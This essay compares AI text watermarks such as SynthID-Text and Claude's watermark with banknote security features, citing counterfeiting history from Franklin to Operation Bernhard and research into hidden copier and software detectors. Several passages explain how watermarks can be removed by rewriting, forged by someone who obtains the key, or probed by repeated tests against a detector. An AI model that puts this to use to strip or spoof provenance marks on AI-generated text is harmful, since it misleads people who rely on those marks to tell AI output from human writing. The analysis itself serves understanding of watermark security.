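# Can secret watermarks in AI-generated text survive public disclosure? The precedent of banknote security features

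## Hidden marks on banknotes and in AI text, and the ways they become known

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that an AI model chooses. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a program with a secret number, called the key, can test a text for it and estimate how likely it is that the model helped write the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the watermark that Google put into its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same technique, which the company adopted for its Claude models to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Banknotes are a much older case. Central banks advertise some of the marks on their notes and keep others secret, and counterfeiters have long studied both. Both cases raise the question of whether a secret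 mark stops working once people learn of it.

The effect of disclosure depends largely on what people learn. A person may know only that a mark exists, know how it works, be able to run the detector, or hold the key itself. It also matters whether that person wants to forge the mark or remove it.

### Three tiers of banknote feature

Banknote designers sort security features by who can check them and with what equipment. The European Central Bank created the usual grading and the rest of the industry adopted it, according to Reconnaissance's industry glossary, *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*.

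People can check a banknote's public security features with only their hands and eyes. The Bank of Finland tells them to feel a euro note, tilt it and look at it against the light, which reveals the watermark, an image that the mill forms in the paper. The watermark is not a secret. Years before the first euro notes, the European Central Bank, in *The security features of the euro banknotes* (1997), promised to publicise the features meant for the public, and it valued the watermark because copying and printing do not easily reproduce it. Public features protect a note because they are hard to make, but they are less effective when people don't look for them. *Currency Design in the United States and Abroad* (Anderson and Williams, 2007) cites research suggesting that many people are unaware of even one security feature in their own country's notes. Central banks have not always been so open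 about these features. Tornare (1998), in *How a central bank perceives the (visual) communication of security features*, recalled an earlier philosophy of discretion, under which the public knew two or three features and the rest pleased mainly printers and central banks.

Machine-readable features are meant for vending, deposit and sorting machines, copiers and image software. A sensor in a vending machine, for example, can detect a pattern in magnetic ink that a customer cannot see. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that cheap readers may sense only one property of a note, while the best take ten or more measurements. Issuers often leave these features unannounced, as with EURion, a pattern of small rings that colour copiers recognise. A security thread can serve two tiers, because it is visible to anyone and can also carry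 magnetic coding, according to *Banknotes that promise maximum security* by the banknote manufacturer G+D. Privately owned machines now do much of the checking. Timmermans, an official of the National Bank of Belgium, told a 2013 conference that professional cash handlers caught over 95% of forged euro notes.

Central-bank-only features are mostly rare chemicals or compounds that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify. One of them is the M-Feature. Its maker, G+D, says in *Unparalleled security* that more than 70 central banks use it, but will not explain publicly how it works. According to Mitchell's *New Features Sought for US Currency*, the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing asked suppliers in 2021 for hidden features that even specialists would find hard to identify and that only a dedicated detector could read.

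An AI text watermark is named after the banknote watermark, the most public of these marks, but it is more like the M-Feature because nobody can check for it by looking.

### How a key can steer a model's word choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, while "sugary" is not, and a reader would hardly care whether "overcast" or "grey" came up. Normally an arbitrary random number determines which word is chosen.

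A watermark replaces that random number with one that the provider can reconstruct later. The software computes this number from the key and the last few tokens (four, in the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues), and it looks random to anyone without the key. In SynthID-Text, the scheme that these Google researchers designed, the software uses the number to assign every candidate token a set of arbitrary scores. It draws a batch of candidates from the model's own probabilities, pairs them off as in a knockout tournament, and keeps the higher-scoring token of each pair until one remains. The tournament therefore cannot introduce words that the model would never have considered. The scores change with the preceding words, so "grey" might win after one phrase and "overcast" after another, and neither becomes more common in the text as a whole.

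Anthropic compares this kind of text watermark to a game of Monopoly where players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi. The rolls are as good as random, so the game plays no differently. But someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves can work out afterwards where the rolls probably came from.

The detector does the equivalent for text by using the key to recompute the scores and checking whether high-scoring tokens turn up more often than chance would explain. It does not need the language model, so it takes little compute to run and is easy to give to somebody else. Every's explainer for general readers, *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), illustrates the count with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in ordinary writing. Eight choices are too few to be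 conclusive, since at even odds about one such paragraph in 28 would have seven or more matches by chance. The same proportion of matches over hundreds of choices would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Detectors do badly on short passages and on text where the model has little freedom. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable next word is "Mathematica", so the key can't affect the choice. Much computer code also leaves the model little choice, as does correcting a few commas in a human essay. Nobody can run the detection test without the key (Raschka, 2026).

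### Four steps of disclosure

Outsiders can learn about a secret mark to different degrees. They may find out that it exists, learn how it works, get access to a detector, or obtain the key.

Central banks formally disclosed the existence of one hidden mark in March 2004, when the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced a Counterfeit Deterrence System that prevents personal computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing banknotes. The public then knew that the mark existed, but not what it was. For Claude's text watermark, this stage lasted four days. Anthropic mentioned the watermark in a help article on 10 August 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reported it the next day. On 13 August, Montti's *Why Anthropic's Claude Watermark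 May Be A New Text-Marking Method* (2026) still called the method a secret and tried to infer it from what the company had revealed. On 14 August, Anthropic identified it as a version of SynthID-Text.

Disclosing how a scheme works gives away more. A published National Research Council report gives the blend of flax and cotton in US currency paper, the height of the microprinted letters (0.2 millimetres) and the colour in which each denomination's security strip glows under ultraviolet light. A counterfeiter who knows these details still lacks the mill that makes the paper, but according to the report, no country's notes carry a feature that a dedicated counterfeiter would find impossible to simulate. In the case of AI text, Google's researchers published the SynthID-Text algorithm in *Nature* in October 2024, and the company released working code but kept the keys in use private.

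Outsiders who have a detector can try something, see whether it passes and try again. Timmermans worried that forgers could open a bank account under a false identity and test their notes on customer-operated machines, though he added that no euro forgeries built to fool such machines had yet appeared. The National Research Council had the same worry about hobbyists getting hold of cash-accepting machines, and suggested note readers that flag repeated attempts. Google's developer guide, *SynthID*, gives providers of text watermarks three options: keep the detector private, let outsiders submit texts to it without handing it over, or release it for anyone to download.

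A detector can also become public before the scheme behind it does. In January 2004, Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* reported that central banks had given image-software companies code to deter the copying of currency, and that Adobe Photoshop was using it to block banknote images. Everyone who bought a version of Photoshop with this code had a working detector, while the Federal Reserve, citing confidentiality agreements, would not say how many companies had adopted the code. Researchers soon reverse-engineered such software, and Murdoch presented this work at a hacker conference in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*.

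The closest thing banknotes have to a watermark key is the means of producing genuine notes, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union during the Second World War. In early 1944 the US Treasury had plates engraved for a currency to use in occupied Germany, and American printers produced more than 500 million of these Allied Military marks, according to HistoryNet. The Soviet Union insisted on printing a portion itself. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Allied Military authority currency, 50 Pfennig* recounts that it then ignored the other Allies' wishes and issued large numbers of marks to its troops, and that inflation followed. By September 1946 the US Army held $250 million more in marks than it had issued, Time reported. The parallel is loose, since the Soviet printing was authorised and the dispute was over quantity, but it shows that whoever holds the means of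 production doesn't need to imitate genuine notes. Google similarly warns developers to store a text watermark's settings, including its keys, "securely and privately", or others may trivially reproduce the watermark.

### Forgery and removal

Forgery means making something that wrongly passes as carrying a genuine mark. Removal means changing marked material until the detector no longer finds the mark. Papers on text watermarks call forgery "spoofing" and removal "scrubbing".

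Counterfeiters usually try to copy a banknote's watermark, because a fake without one is less convincing. *Currency Security and Forensics* (Chambers, Yan and colleagues) describes their aim as passable reproductions, which they achieve by mastering the features they know about. Users of AI text more often want to remove the watermark, as when a student passes off a model's essay as their own. Some people do have a motive to forge text watermarks, but it is more specialised. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of someone who produces harmful text and uses a forged watermark to attribute it to an AI provider whose model never wrote it.

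Removing a watermark from AI text also has a narrower counterpart in banknotes. Someone who wants to copy a note on a machine that refuses banknotes must keep the machine from detecting the hidden mark, although the finished counterfeit must still convince a shopkeeper.

Disclosure affects forgery and removal differently, because forging a text watermark requires some knowledge of which tokens the key favours, while removing one may require none. According to Google's documentation, the SynthID-Text watermark remains detectable after cropping, small edits and mild paraphrase, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite that replaces every word removes the watermark. A writer who rephrases everything may do this without having heard of watermarks. Disclosure can still reduce the editing needed, since a person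 with access to a detector can stop as soon as it no longer detects the watermark.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers hold that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. This is the modern form of a requirement in *La cryptographie militaire*, in which the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher in January 1883. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. By "secret" he meant the tables, codebooks and mechanical devices that an army uses, not the key. He reasoned that too many people have to handle the equipment, and any engagement in which one of them takes part could give it away.

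Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, reads the principle as an instruction to designers, who should assume the method is public while they create it but may still keep it secret afterwards. So a provider can hide its watermarking scheme without violating the principle, as long as the watermark would still work if the scheme became known.

SynthID-Text follows this pattern, with a published method and a private number. A central-bank-only feature does not, because the feature itself is secret. If forgers identify the compound and learn to imitate its signal, the bank has no number to change, so it must alter its notes or its sensors, which is slow. Timmermans observed that when a new 5-euro note came out in May 2013, operators needed several months to adapt all their existing machines.

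Changing a key is easier than changing a banknote, but Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage. Some officers of his day argued that a breakable cipher was good enough because its key could always be changed. He replied that a long campaign rarely allows a change on demand, and that once the enemy has broken one message, they can read every other message sent under the same key. A watermark provider has a similar problem. It can choose a new key for future text, but the text it has already generated still carries the old pattern, and a forger can keep imitating that pattern for as long as detectors accept it.

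Kerckhoffs, however, was writing about ciphers, which keep a message unreadable. A watermark has to resist forgery and also survive rewriting. A secret key is the natural defence against forgery, but it does not by itself protect the watermark from rewriting. A text watermark could therefore fully meet his second requirement against forgers and still be removed by paraphrasing.

### What each kind of evidence can show

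The banknote record is the longest, and it comes from criminals with money at stake. But it contains the least evidence about secret features, which are the closest comparison to secret watermarks in text. Anderson and Williams worked from public information and left covert features out of their study, and a central bank whose secret feature was compromised would have little reason to announce it. The lack of reported failures among central-bank-only features could therefore mean that they have stayed secret or that their failures were not made public.

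Mathematical proofs can cover every possible attacker within stated limits of access and computing power, which no collection of cases can. They apply only to the scheme and the assumptions they start from, so a proof that nobody can work out the key from marked text does not rule out an employee copying the key.

Laboratory experiments measure success and cost, but usually under conditions the researchers control. Jovanović and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with a small open model on their own machines because the Gemini app was unsuitable for thousands of similar queries. Their figures apply to the published scheme with its default settings, and Google's deployed version may differ.

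Large-scale public use tests AI text watermarks under real conditions, but the record so far is short. On 20 November 2026, Stellman reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no way to test for Claude's watermark because AI labs tightly control the detectors and keys. People who try to remove the watermark therefore mostly cannot tell whether they succeeded, and outsiders cannot count how many have.

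## What counterfeiting cases show about banknote features

For five cases of banknote counterfeiting between the 1730s and the 2010s, historians and investigators have worked out much of what the issuer kept secret, what anyone could see and how the counterfeiters succeeded. As far as the evidence shows, none depended on a leaked secret about a security feature. Most of the forgers studied genuine notes, which an issuer has to circulate publicly, or relied on people not to check the forgeries. One tricked the printer of the genuine notes into printing more.

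### Franklin's leaves, paper and ink

After opening a printing house in 1728, Benjamin Franklin printed nearly 2.5 million notes, worth £903,410, for Pennsylvania, Delaware and New Jersey. In *Multiscale analysis of Benjamin Franklin's innovations in American paper money*, Manukyan, Yeghishyan and colleagues (2023) used X-rays, lasers and electron microscopes to compare notes by Franklin and his associates with those of other colonial printers and with counterfeits. They examined more than 600 American notes from 1709 to 1790.

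Franklin's best-known protection was a leaf print on the backs of notes, which he began making from impressions of real leaves in the late 1730s. A counterfeiter could hardly copy the fine veins by hand. Anyone could see the leaf, but they couldn't tell from the note how Franklin had transferred it to the press. He also deliberately misspelled certain words on different denominations to guard against people altering a note's value. Anyone who compared two notes could find the misspellings, but a forger might overlook them.

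The clearest sign of deliberate secrecy is that Franklin recorded his 1742 and 1743 dealings with the papermaker Anthony Newhouse in a separate ledger, which nobody has found. Later in the decade he bought "money paper" from Newhouse, and historians suspect that he kept the accounts apart to protect the paper's security features. The laboratory analysis found two possible features. Notes from Franklin's network contain blue fibres dyed with indigo, and all the examined notes from after 1754 also contain flakes of muscovite, a mineral that glints when the paper tilts. A counterfeit New Jersey note dated 1764 has no such flakes.

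The evidence about the ink is weaker. Franklin's black pigment came from graphite, while the counterfeits of his network's notes contain calcium and phosphorus, a sign of burnt bone. But most legitimate printers outside the network also used burnt bone, and no shopkeeper could have tested which pigment a note contained. A historian quoted in The New York Times' *What Benjamin Franklin Learned While Fighting Counterfeiters* (2023) wanted the notes compared with Franklin's other publications to see whether he used a separate ink for money.

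Whatever the ledger contained, the paper's composition did not stay secret. The fibres and flakes were visible in every note, and Franklin's former associates used them again in the Continental currency that paid for the War of Independence. In 1779 an American commodore reported that a British ship bound for New York carried counterfeiting materials, including "paper with silk and glass in it", a fair description of coloured threads and mineral flakes. Manukyan and colleagues blame British counterfeits for the hyperinflation that followed, although Congress was also printing heavily.

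They do not describe any change to the notes in response. The flakes grew larger over the decades and were largest in Continental notes, but this may have been done to make the paper tougher. US notes have also had coloured material in their paper since 1862, and those of $5 or more now have an embedded security thread (Associated Press, 2023).

### The Bank of England's small notes, 1797 to 1821

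The Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold in February 1797, during the war with France. To replace the missing coins, it issued £1 and £2 notes. Its smallest note had previously been £5, worth more than £500 today. Many of the people who now had to use paper money had rarely seen a banknote. According to a Bank of England history of the note, its printers made about 2,000 notes a day before 1797, and by 1800 they were making about 15,000 a day in £1 and £2 notes alone. Adam (2023) adds in *Inimitable notes* that the Bank often re-engraved worn plates to save time, so even genuine notes varied in quality.

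The paper's main protection, its watermark, was public. In 1801 the Bank advertised that its new £1 and £2 notes would have wavy lines in the paper, in a notice reproduced by the history website Mother Bedford. An Act of Parliament gave the Bank a monopoly on this watermark, according to British Notes' *The Search for the Inimitable Note*. The *Forgery Act 1861* still made it an offence to possess a mould for such paper without authority. The watermark therefore relied on the law and the difficulty of making the paper, not on secrecy.

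The Bank also had a less obvious mark. Crosby's *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery* cites the trial of a French forger, where the Bank's engraver, Garnet Terry, testified about some counterfeit £2 notes. He said he "could not have sworn to the forgery" without a single mark, changed every month, on the genuine notes. This mark is the closest thing in these cases to a key that the issuer keeps replacing, although anyone who knew where to look could see the current mark on a genuine note. A newspaper printed the testimony in September 1797, so forgers could learn that the mark existed.

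Forgery was on a far larger scale than for any modern currency in this section. Between January 1812 and April 1818, Bank officers stamped "Forged" on 131,331 pieces of paper, more than 107,000 of them £1 notes, according to an article from one of Charles Dickens's magazines on Dickens Journals Online. That is about 57 a day, compared with the roughly 30,000 notes a day the Bank was producing a few years earlier. The count excludes forgeries that never reached the Bank.

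The 1801 advertisement shows that the small notes already had wavy lines in their watermark, so the 131,331 forgeries came after the Bank had introduced and publicised the feature. Adam, a curator at the Bank, instead presents the lines as the outcome of a search for better designs that began in 1817, and says that they were too complex and costly for most counterfeiters. But forgers probably did not need to match them. When Terry copied another proposed design in the early 1800s, the Bank concluded that even a rough imitation might fool the public. Mother Bedford also tells of a skilled counterfeiter named Price who, from 1780, copied an earlier watermark so accurately in his own paper that the Bank accepted his notes.

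The Bank responded mainly with prosecutions. It prosecuted more than 2,000 people between 1797 and 1821, according to British History Online. In 1817 alone, 142 prosecutions led to 95 convictions and 32 executions. Adam counts more than 300 death sentences between 1797 and 1817, while the Bank of England's *Freshfields Prison Correspondence 1781-1840* gives more than 300 as the number of people hanged. Courts often reprieved condemned prisoners in this period, so the count of sentences is the safer figure. The executions did not stop the forgeries, and the article in Dickens's magazine reports that false notes still arrived at a rate of a hundred a day.

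The Bank also tested new designs by trying to forge them. It asked inventors for notes that nobody could copy, then paid engravers to copy them, reasoning that a criminal could copy anything its own staff could. The last firm in the competition, Applegath & Cowper, printed complicated geometric patterns in several colours. The Bank's engravers made almost indistinguishable copies of these too, and the Bank kept its old design.

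In 1821 the Bank resumed payments in gold and stopped issuing notes below £5, which forgers had copied most. The people least used to paper money no longer had to judge whether such notes were genuine. Crosby attributes the return to gold to inflation and the national debt rather than to public anger over the hangings.

### Portugal, 1925

Artur Alves Reis based his banknote fraud on how the Bank of Portugal worked and did not have to copy any security feature. According to Wigan's *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (2004), he thought of the plan in 1924 while in prison in Oporto. He learned from a former prime minister's speech in Congress that the Bank sometimes had notes printed secretly, without entering them in its books. He also found that it had no department responsible for preventing duplicate serial numbers.

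Reis then posed as the Bank's agent. His associates took forged contracts and letters to Waterlow and Sons, the London firm that printed Portugal's 500-escudo notes, and asked it to print more. They said the money would finance a loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony, and that the loan had to stay secret because the Bank's directors were so divided over it. The printers expected the Bank to stamp the notes "Angola", which would cut their value by 90%, according to the magazine Cabinet (2006). Reis had to supply the serial numbers himself.

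Waterlow asked the Bank's governor for confirmation, but it sent the request through one of Reis's associates, and Reis forged the reply. The demand for secrecy, which sounded normal for a central bank, kept Waterlow from using any channel that Reis did not control.

The Waterlow notes were genuine in every physical respect, since they came from the Bank of Portugal's own plates. When a suspicious bank manager sent one to the Bank, it replied that the note was good. In 1925 Reis put 200,000 of them into circulation, then worth about £1 million. Wigan calculates that they added 5.9% to Portugal's currency and bank reserves and equalled 0.88% of the country's annual economic output. Reis used some of the money to found a bank, and he began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against counterfeiters of its notes.

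The newspaper *O Século* exposed Reis after it began asking, in November 1925, how his new bank could lend so much without taking deposits. The attention led a counterfeiting expert to examine the bank's notes. They looked entirely genuine, but some had duplicate serial numbers. The Bank of Portugal's board decided that it could hardly tell good notes from bad, so it withdrew every 500-escudo note and gave the public until 26 December to exchange them.

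Reis received a 20-year sentence, and in 1932 the House of Lords awarded the Bank of Portugal £610,392 in its case against the printer. Wigan argues that the scandal's largest effect was political, because it damaged confidence in a government that fell to a military coup in May 1926, though he concedes that nobody can show what would have happened without it. The false notes had the real mark, so a better mark would not have helped the Bank of Portugal, and only a record kept outside the notes could expose them. For a secret text watermark, the comparable event would be someone obtaining the key by deceiving an employee or supplier.

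### Operation Bernhard

Germany forged British banknotes in the Second World War with far more resources than any criminal had. In early 1940 a German intelligence officer, Alfred Naujocks, received orders to set up a factory to forge them, according to a history by The National Archives in London. Hitler wanted aircraft to scatter the forgeries over Britain so that people would stop trusting their money. The air drop never took place, but the forging continued under the name Operation Bernhard. From December 1942, prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, some of them convicted forgers, did the work.

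The paper and watermark of a Bank of England note were public, and the Germans learned to reproduce both. They spent months analysing genuine notes, according to the Museum of the National Bank of Belgium, and the Bank of England could not always detect the forgeries. A Bank expert later found a couple of imperfections, but thought that even a specialist comparing a forgery with a genuine note would scarcely notice them.

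According to the Bank of England, the Germans tried to work out its system of serial numbers and failed, so they reused numbers from genuine notes. In 1943 a forged note reached the Bank through a British bank in Morocco. A clerk looked up its number in the ledgers of withdrawn notes and saw that the Bank had already paid it. As in Portugal, a nearly perfect note was detected because its serial number was a duplicate.

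This check could catch a forgery only if it came back to the Bank after the genuine note with the same number. By the end of the war the prisoners had made 8,965,085 notes with a face value of £134.6 million. British investigators estimated that 671,622 of them, with a face value of £10.4 million, had entered circulation, mostly in Spain, Portugal, France, the Low Countries and the Near East. German spies carried some into Britain, because their own service had bought them on the black market in Lisbon, believing they were genuine.

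Sources differ on how far the forgeries led the Bank of England to withdraw its notes above £5. The Bank says it withdrew them all in response to the forgeries, and it did not issue a £10 note again until 1964. The National Archives, in a reply to a reader of its history, says that notes of £10 and over stopped being legal tender on 1 May 1945 more because of problems in policing exchange controls. The forgeries had a clearer effect on the £5 note. When their extent became apparent later that year, the Bank hurried out a new version with a metallic strip.

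The operation did most of its damage abroad. MI5, the British security service, wrote in 1945 that nobody in neutral Europe would accept Bank of England notes except at a very large discount. Most of those notes must have been genuine, but people knew they could not tell them from forgeries, so the genuine notes lost value too.

### The superdollar

Very accurate counterfeits of the US $100 note, known as superdollars or supernotes, turned up in several countries from about 1989. The United States attributed them to North Korea, which denied making them. The counterfeiters imitated the paper and raised printing of a note whose features were mostly public. Nobody outside the operation knows how many they made, because seizures and notes handed in by banks give only a minimum.

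The US Treasury redesigned the $100 note in 1996, adding a larger, off-centre portrait, a watermark and ink that changes colour as the viewer tilts the note. Counterfeiters then produced superdollars in this design as well. The 2013 version added a blue ribbon, woven into the paper, with small images that shift when the note moves. The government advertised all these features, and forgers could study them on any genuine note.

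Unlike the Portuguese board in 1925, the Treasury did not withdraw the old notes. Every earlier design remains legal tender, so a forger can still imitate an old one, although old notes now attract more suspicion. In 2021 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing looked for features that only a dedicated detector could read, which suggests that it did not want to rely on public features alone.

### How advertised features perform today

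Euro and sterling notes rely heavily on features that their issuers teach to the public, and counterfeits of both are rare. Authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). This rate is one of the lowest since the euro's launch. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, reports 554,000 counterfeits and a rate of 18 per million for 2024.

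The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* reports about 200,000 counterfeit sterling notes in 2025, or fewer than 41 per million notes. According to Bira (2026), an association of independent retailers, this was twice the number in 2024, which had been the lowest in more than 30 years. In July 2026 the Bank was campaigning for shops to make two quick checks on each note. A comparable figure for the dollar would have to be partly estimated, because much US currency circulates abroad.

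Most counterfeit euros are easy to detect, according to the ECB, because they have either no security features or very poor imitations. Their makers rely on cashiers being too hurried to check, as forgers in 1812 relied on labourers who had never handled paper money. This is good evidence that a security feature that is hard to make still works after it is made public.

The low rates depend on machine checks as well as public features. The Bank of England finds the vast majority of counterfeits when the cash industry sorts notes by machine, often after the fakes have been used only once. Advertised features may lead forgers to try to fool people rather than machines, while the machines, whose tests are less public, remove the fakes from circulation.

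Advertised features do not guarantee a low counterfeiting rate either. UK Finance, a banking trade body, reports that in 2024 there were 376 counterfeits per million notes issued by Scottish banks. With 339 million of these notes in circulation, that would mean about 127,000 fakes, more than the Bank of England counted that year among 4.6 billion of its own notes. The gap is so large that the two bodies may be counting differently.

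### What the record leaves out

These figures include only detected counterfeits. Reis's notes would have added nothing to Portugal's count for most of 1925, because the central bank had examined one and passed it as genuine. Historians have a much better total for Operation Bernhard than the Bank's clerks could have compiled, because the Germans kept count of every note they printed and investigators obtained the figures, but few counterfeiters leave such records. Modern rates also compare the fakes caught over a year with the genuine notes in circulation at one time, so they do not give the chance that a particular note is fake.

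Secret features are even harder to study. In these five cases, we know of only one private mark that an official relied on. It changed every month, and it became public because the Bank needed Terry's evidence to convict a forger. The surviving cases therefore overrepresent spectacular frauds that ended in a trial, a scandal or a military defeat.

A feature's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. People saw this problem as early as 1818. According to Hansard, Sir James Mackintosh asked Parliament that February for the number of forgery prosecutions in the 14 years before 1797 and the 14 years after, to show how the end of gold payments had affected crime. But in the second period the Bank had issued many more notes, to different people, and had prosecuted more vigorously.

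Modern sterling figures raise the same difficulty. The Bank moved its £10 note from paper to polymer, a plastic that is harder to imitate, in September 2017, and its £20 note in February 2020. The Bank of England's *Banknote statistics* give the number of counterfeits, rounded to the nearest thousand:

| Year | Fake £10 notes | Fake £20 notes | All denominations | Seized in bulk before circulation |
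|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 249,000 | 435,000 | 705,000 | 8,000 |
| 2016 | 23,000 | 303,000 | 355,000 | 8,000 |
| 2019 | 3,000 | 405,000 | 455,000 | 536,000 |
| 2020 | 8,000 | 159,000 | 190,000 | 37,000 |
| 2024 | 5,000 | 87,000 | 99,000 | 65,000 |
| 2025 | 15,000 | 178,000 | 200,000 | 18,000 |

Fake £10 notes fell by more than 90% between 2013 and 2016, before the polymer version existed. Fake £20 notes fell by 61% in 2020, the year their polymer version came out. The pandemic also kept people out of shops that year, and in 2019 police had seized more than half a million counterfeits before they reached circulation. The Bank of England credits a combination of polymer, the withdrawal of paper notes, policing and the move to electronic payments. Copiers and image software that refuse to reproduce banknotes may have helped too, but the totals don't show their separate effect.

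The increase in 2025 is no easier to explain. The number of fake £20 notes doubled in a year, although the newest genuine notes differed from earlier ones mainly in having King Charles's portrait. Counterfeiters may have become better at imitating polymer, or the police may have missed one large workshop.

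## What researchers found when they examined hidden marks for copiers, software and printers

Copiers and image software that block banknotes detect them by marks that central banks did not at first announce. Independent researchers began to publish what they had learned about these marks in 2002. They later decoded the hidden yellow dots that colour laser printers add to each page, which help police trace a counterfeit to the machine that printed it. The researchers worked from banknotes, ordinary software and printed pages, which anyone could obtain.

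### The EURion pattern

Banknote designers first tried to defeat copiers through the printed design alone. As Murdoch explains in *Software detection of banknote images* (2006), notes carry fine patterns that turn into visible distortions on a low-resolution copy, but newer machines copy too sharply for this to work. Manufacturers therefore built a detector for a particular mark into colour copiers, which will not copy anything that carries it.

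In *The EURion Constellation*, a single page dated 8 February 2002, the University of Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn wrote that copiers search for a mark made of five circles, each a millimetre across, in a characteristic arrangement. The circles are usually yellow, but green or orange on some notes. They show up best in the blue channel of a scan, which records blue light, because yellow ink reflects little of it. A copier can find circles of a known size with a standard filter and then check whether five of them are in the right positions.

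Kuhn chose the name because he first noticed the pattern on euro notes, according to *Photoshop and Currency*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. The US $20 note that was new in January 2004 has the same pattern, formed by the zeros of the small yellow "20"s scattered across its back.

Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) reports that the colour copier in the test refused anything with the pattern and copied anything without it, so it was recognising the five circles and not the banknote. This allows a kind of forgery, because anyone who knows the arrangement can print it on an ordinary letter and make the copier refuse the letter. It also allows a kind of removal, because the copier would accept a banknote image without the circles. The mark has no key, so Kuhn's page contains the essential information for both.

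Murdoch's result covers one copier, and neither publication reports how many copier models use the pattern, how far the circles can shift before a machine misses them, or who chose the design.

Central banks kept using the pattern after Kuhn published it in February 2002. He had seen it on pound, mark and euro notes. The United States then issued its $20 note with the pattern, although US authorities could have settled the design before he published. In 2006 Murdoch described the pattern as a feature of many countries' banknotes. Central banks may have kept it because it is hard to replace, whether or not it works well. Copiers already in offices recognise only the existing circles, so a new pattern would at first protect notes only against new machines. Neither researcher measured how many counterfeits the copiers prevented.

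### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

The Counterfeit Deterrence System does for personal computers roughly what EURion does for copiers. Central banks wanted it because forgers were switching to home equipment. Digitally made notes rose from 1% of US counterfeits in 1995 to 40% in 2002, according to government figures in Wired's *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (2004).

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) authorised the work on 8 May 2000. The Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) announced the decision two days later and called on the computer industry to help. Fraud Intelligence's *Making money* reported that a spokeswoman gave no technical details but said a PC user who tried to copy a note would be "referred to a website". The central banks had disclosed their plan years before they confirmed that any product contained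 the system.

The software was hard to keep secret because it interrupted people's printing, and the website helped to expose it. HP had shipped the software since at least the summer of 2002. In 2002 and 2003 people posted messages about the site's address appearing on paper when they tried to print certain banknotes. In January 2004 Richard Smith, a security researcher, searched his own computer for the address and found it inside the driver for an HP photo printer. Harkless's *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures* (2004), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces Smith's account. Smith added that the printers stopped after about an inch of the image.

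Adobe added the system to its Photoshop CS image editor in October 2003 and, at the central banks' request, did not mention it in the instructions. The system became widely known in January 2004 after a customer complained in a support forum that the program behaved strangely with an image of a $20 note, according to CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*.

The central banks had expected this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, used public-records requests to obtain government documents on hidden anti-counterfeiting measures, and it hosts emails from that week. On 7 January an Adobe manager warned the Bank of Canada that the online outcry had begun, a little later than he had expected. The next day Eugenie Foster of the Federal Reserve forwarded his message to colleagues. Foster's *Cat's out of the bag* (2004) describes the situation as "unfolding much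 as we anticipated". The central banks had also given Adobe a kit for answering journalists and customers.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which commissioned the system, guarded the method much more carefully. It gave software companies a finished component that they could build into a program but not read. Wired reported that even Adobe did not know how it worked. Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, told Murdoch that including the component was optional and that they had no access to its source code. Adobe could still judge the component by its behaviour, and had rejected earlier versions because they mistook too many harmless images for money.

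Murdoch studied the component the same way, but more systematically. He wrote software that generated many test images and recorded which ones Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro would open. Because the detector ran on his own computer, nobody could notice or limit his attempts. Access cost little more than a copy of the program, which was $649 for Photoshop CS.

One of his first results was that EURion was neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger the software's detector. The software opened an image of part of a £10 note that contained every known instance of the EURion circles. When he widened the image by a single column of pixels, the software refused it, and it still refused it after he blanked out the circles. Readers of Kuhn's page who had assumed that it also explained Photoshop were wrong.

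Next he looked for the parts of a note that triggered detection. At points spaced across a scan of an English £20 note, he found the smallest square that the software still recognised. The smallest of these squares was 319 pixels on each side, about 1.5% of the area of the scan. The mark must therefore be repeated or spread across the note, so cropping an image would not reliably remove it. Detection was strongest in areas that seemed to contain very fine lines at varying angles, according to slides that Murdoch and Ben Laurie, a software developer, presented in December 2004.

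Murdoch also measured how much he had to compress, blur, rotate or stretch a piece of the note before the software stopped recognising it. Each kind of change prevented recognition once it was strong enough. Researchers use the same kind of test to measure how well digital watermarks survive editing.

The software's response times also gave Murdoch clues about the structure of its code, which the designers had hidden. Ordinary pictures opened quickly, and unaltered banknotes produced the error message after a short wait. Altered notes close to the limit of detection took a few seconds longer, whether or not the software accepted them. Murdoch inferred that the software runs a series of tests and uses the slower, probably more accurate ones only when the earlier results are unclear.

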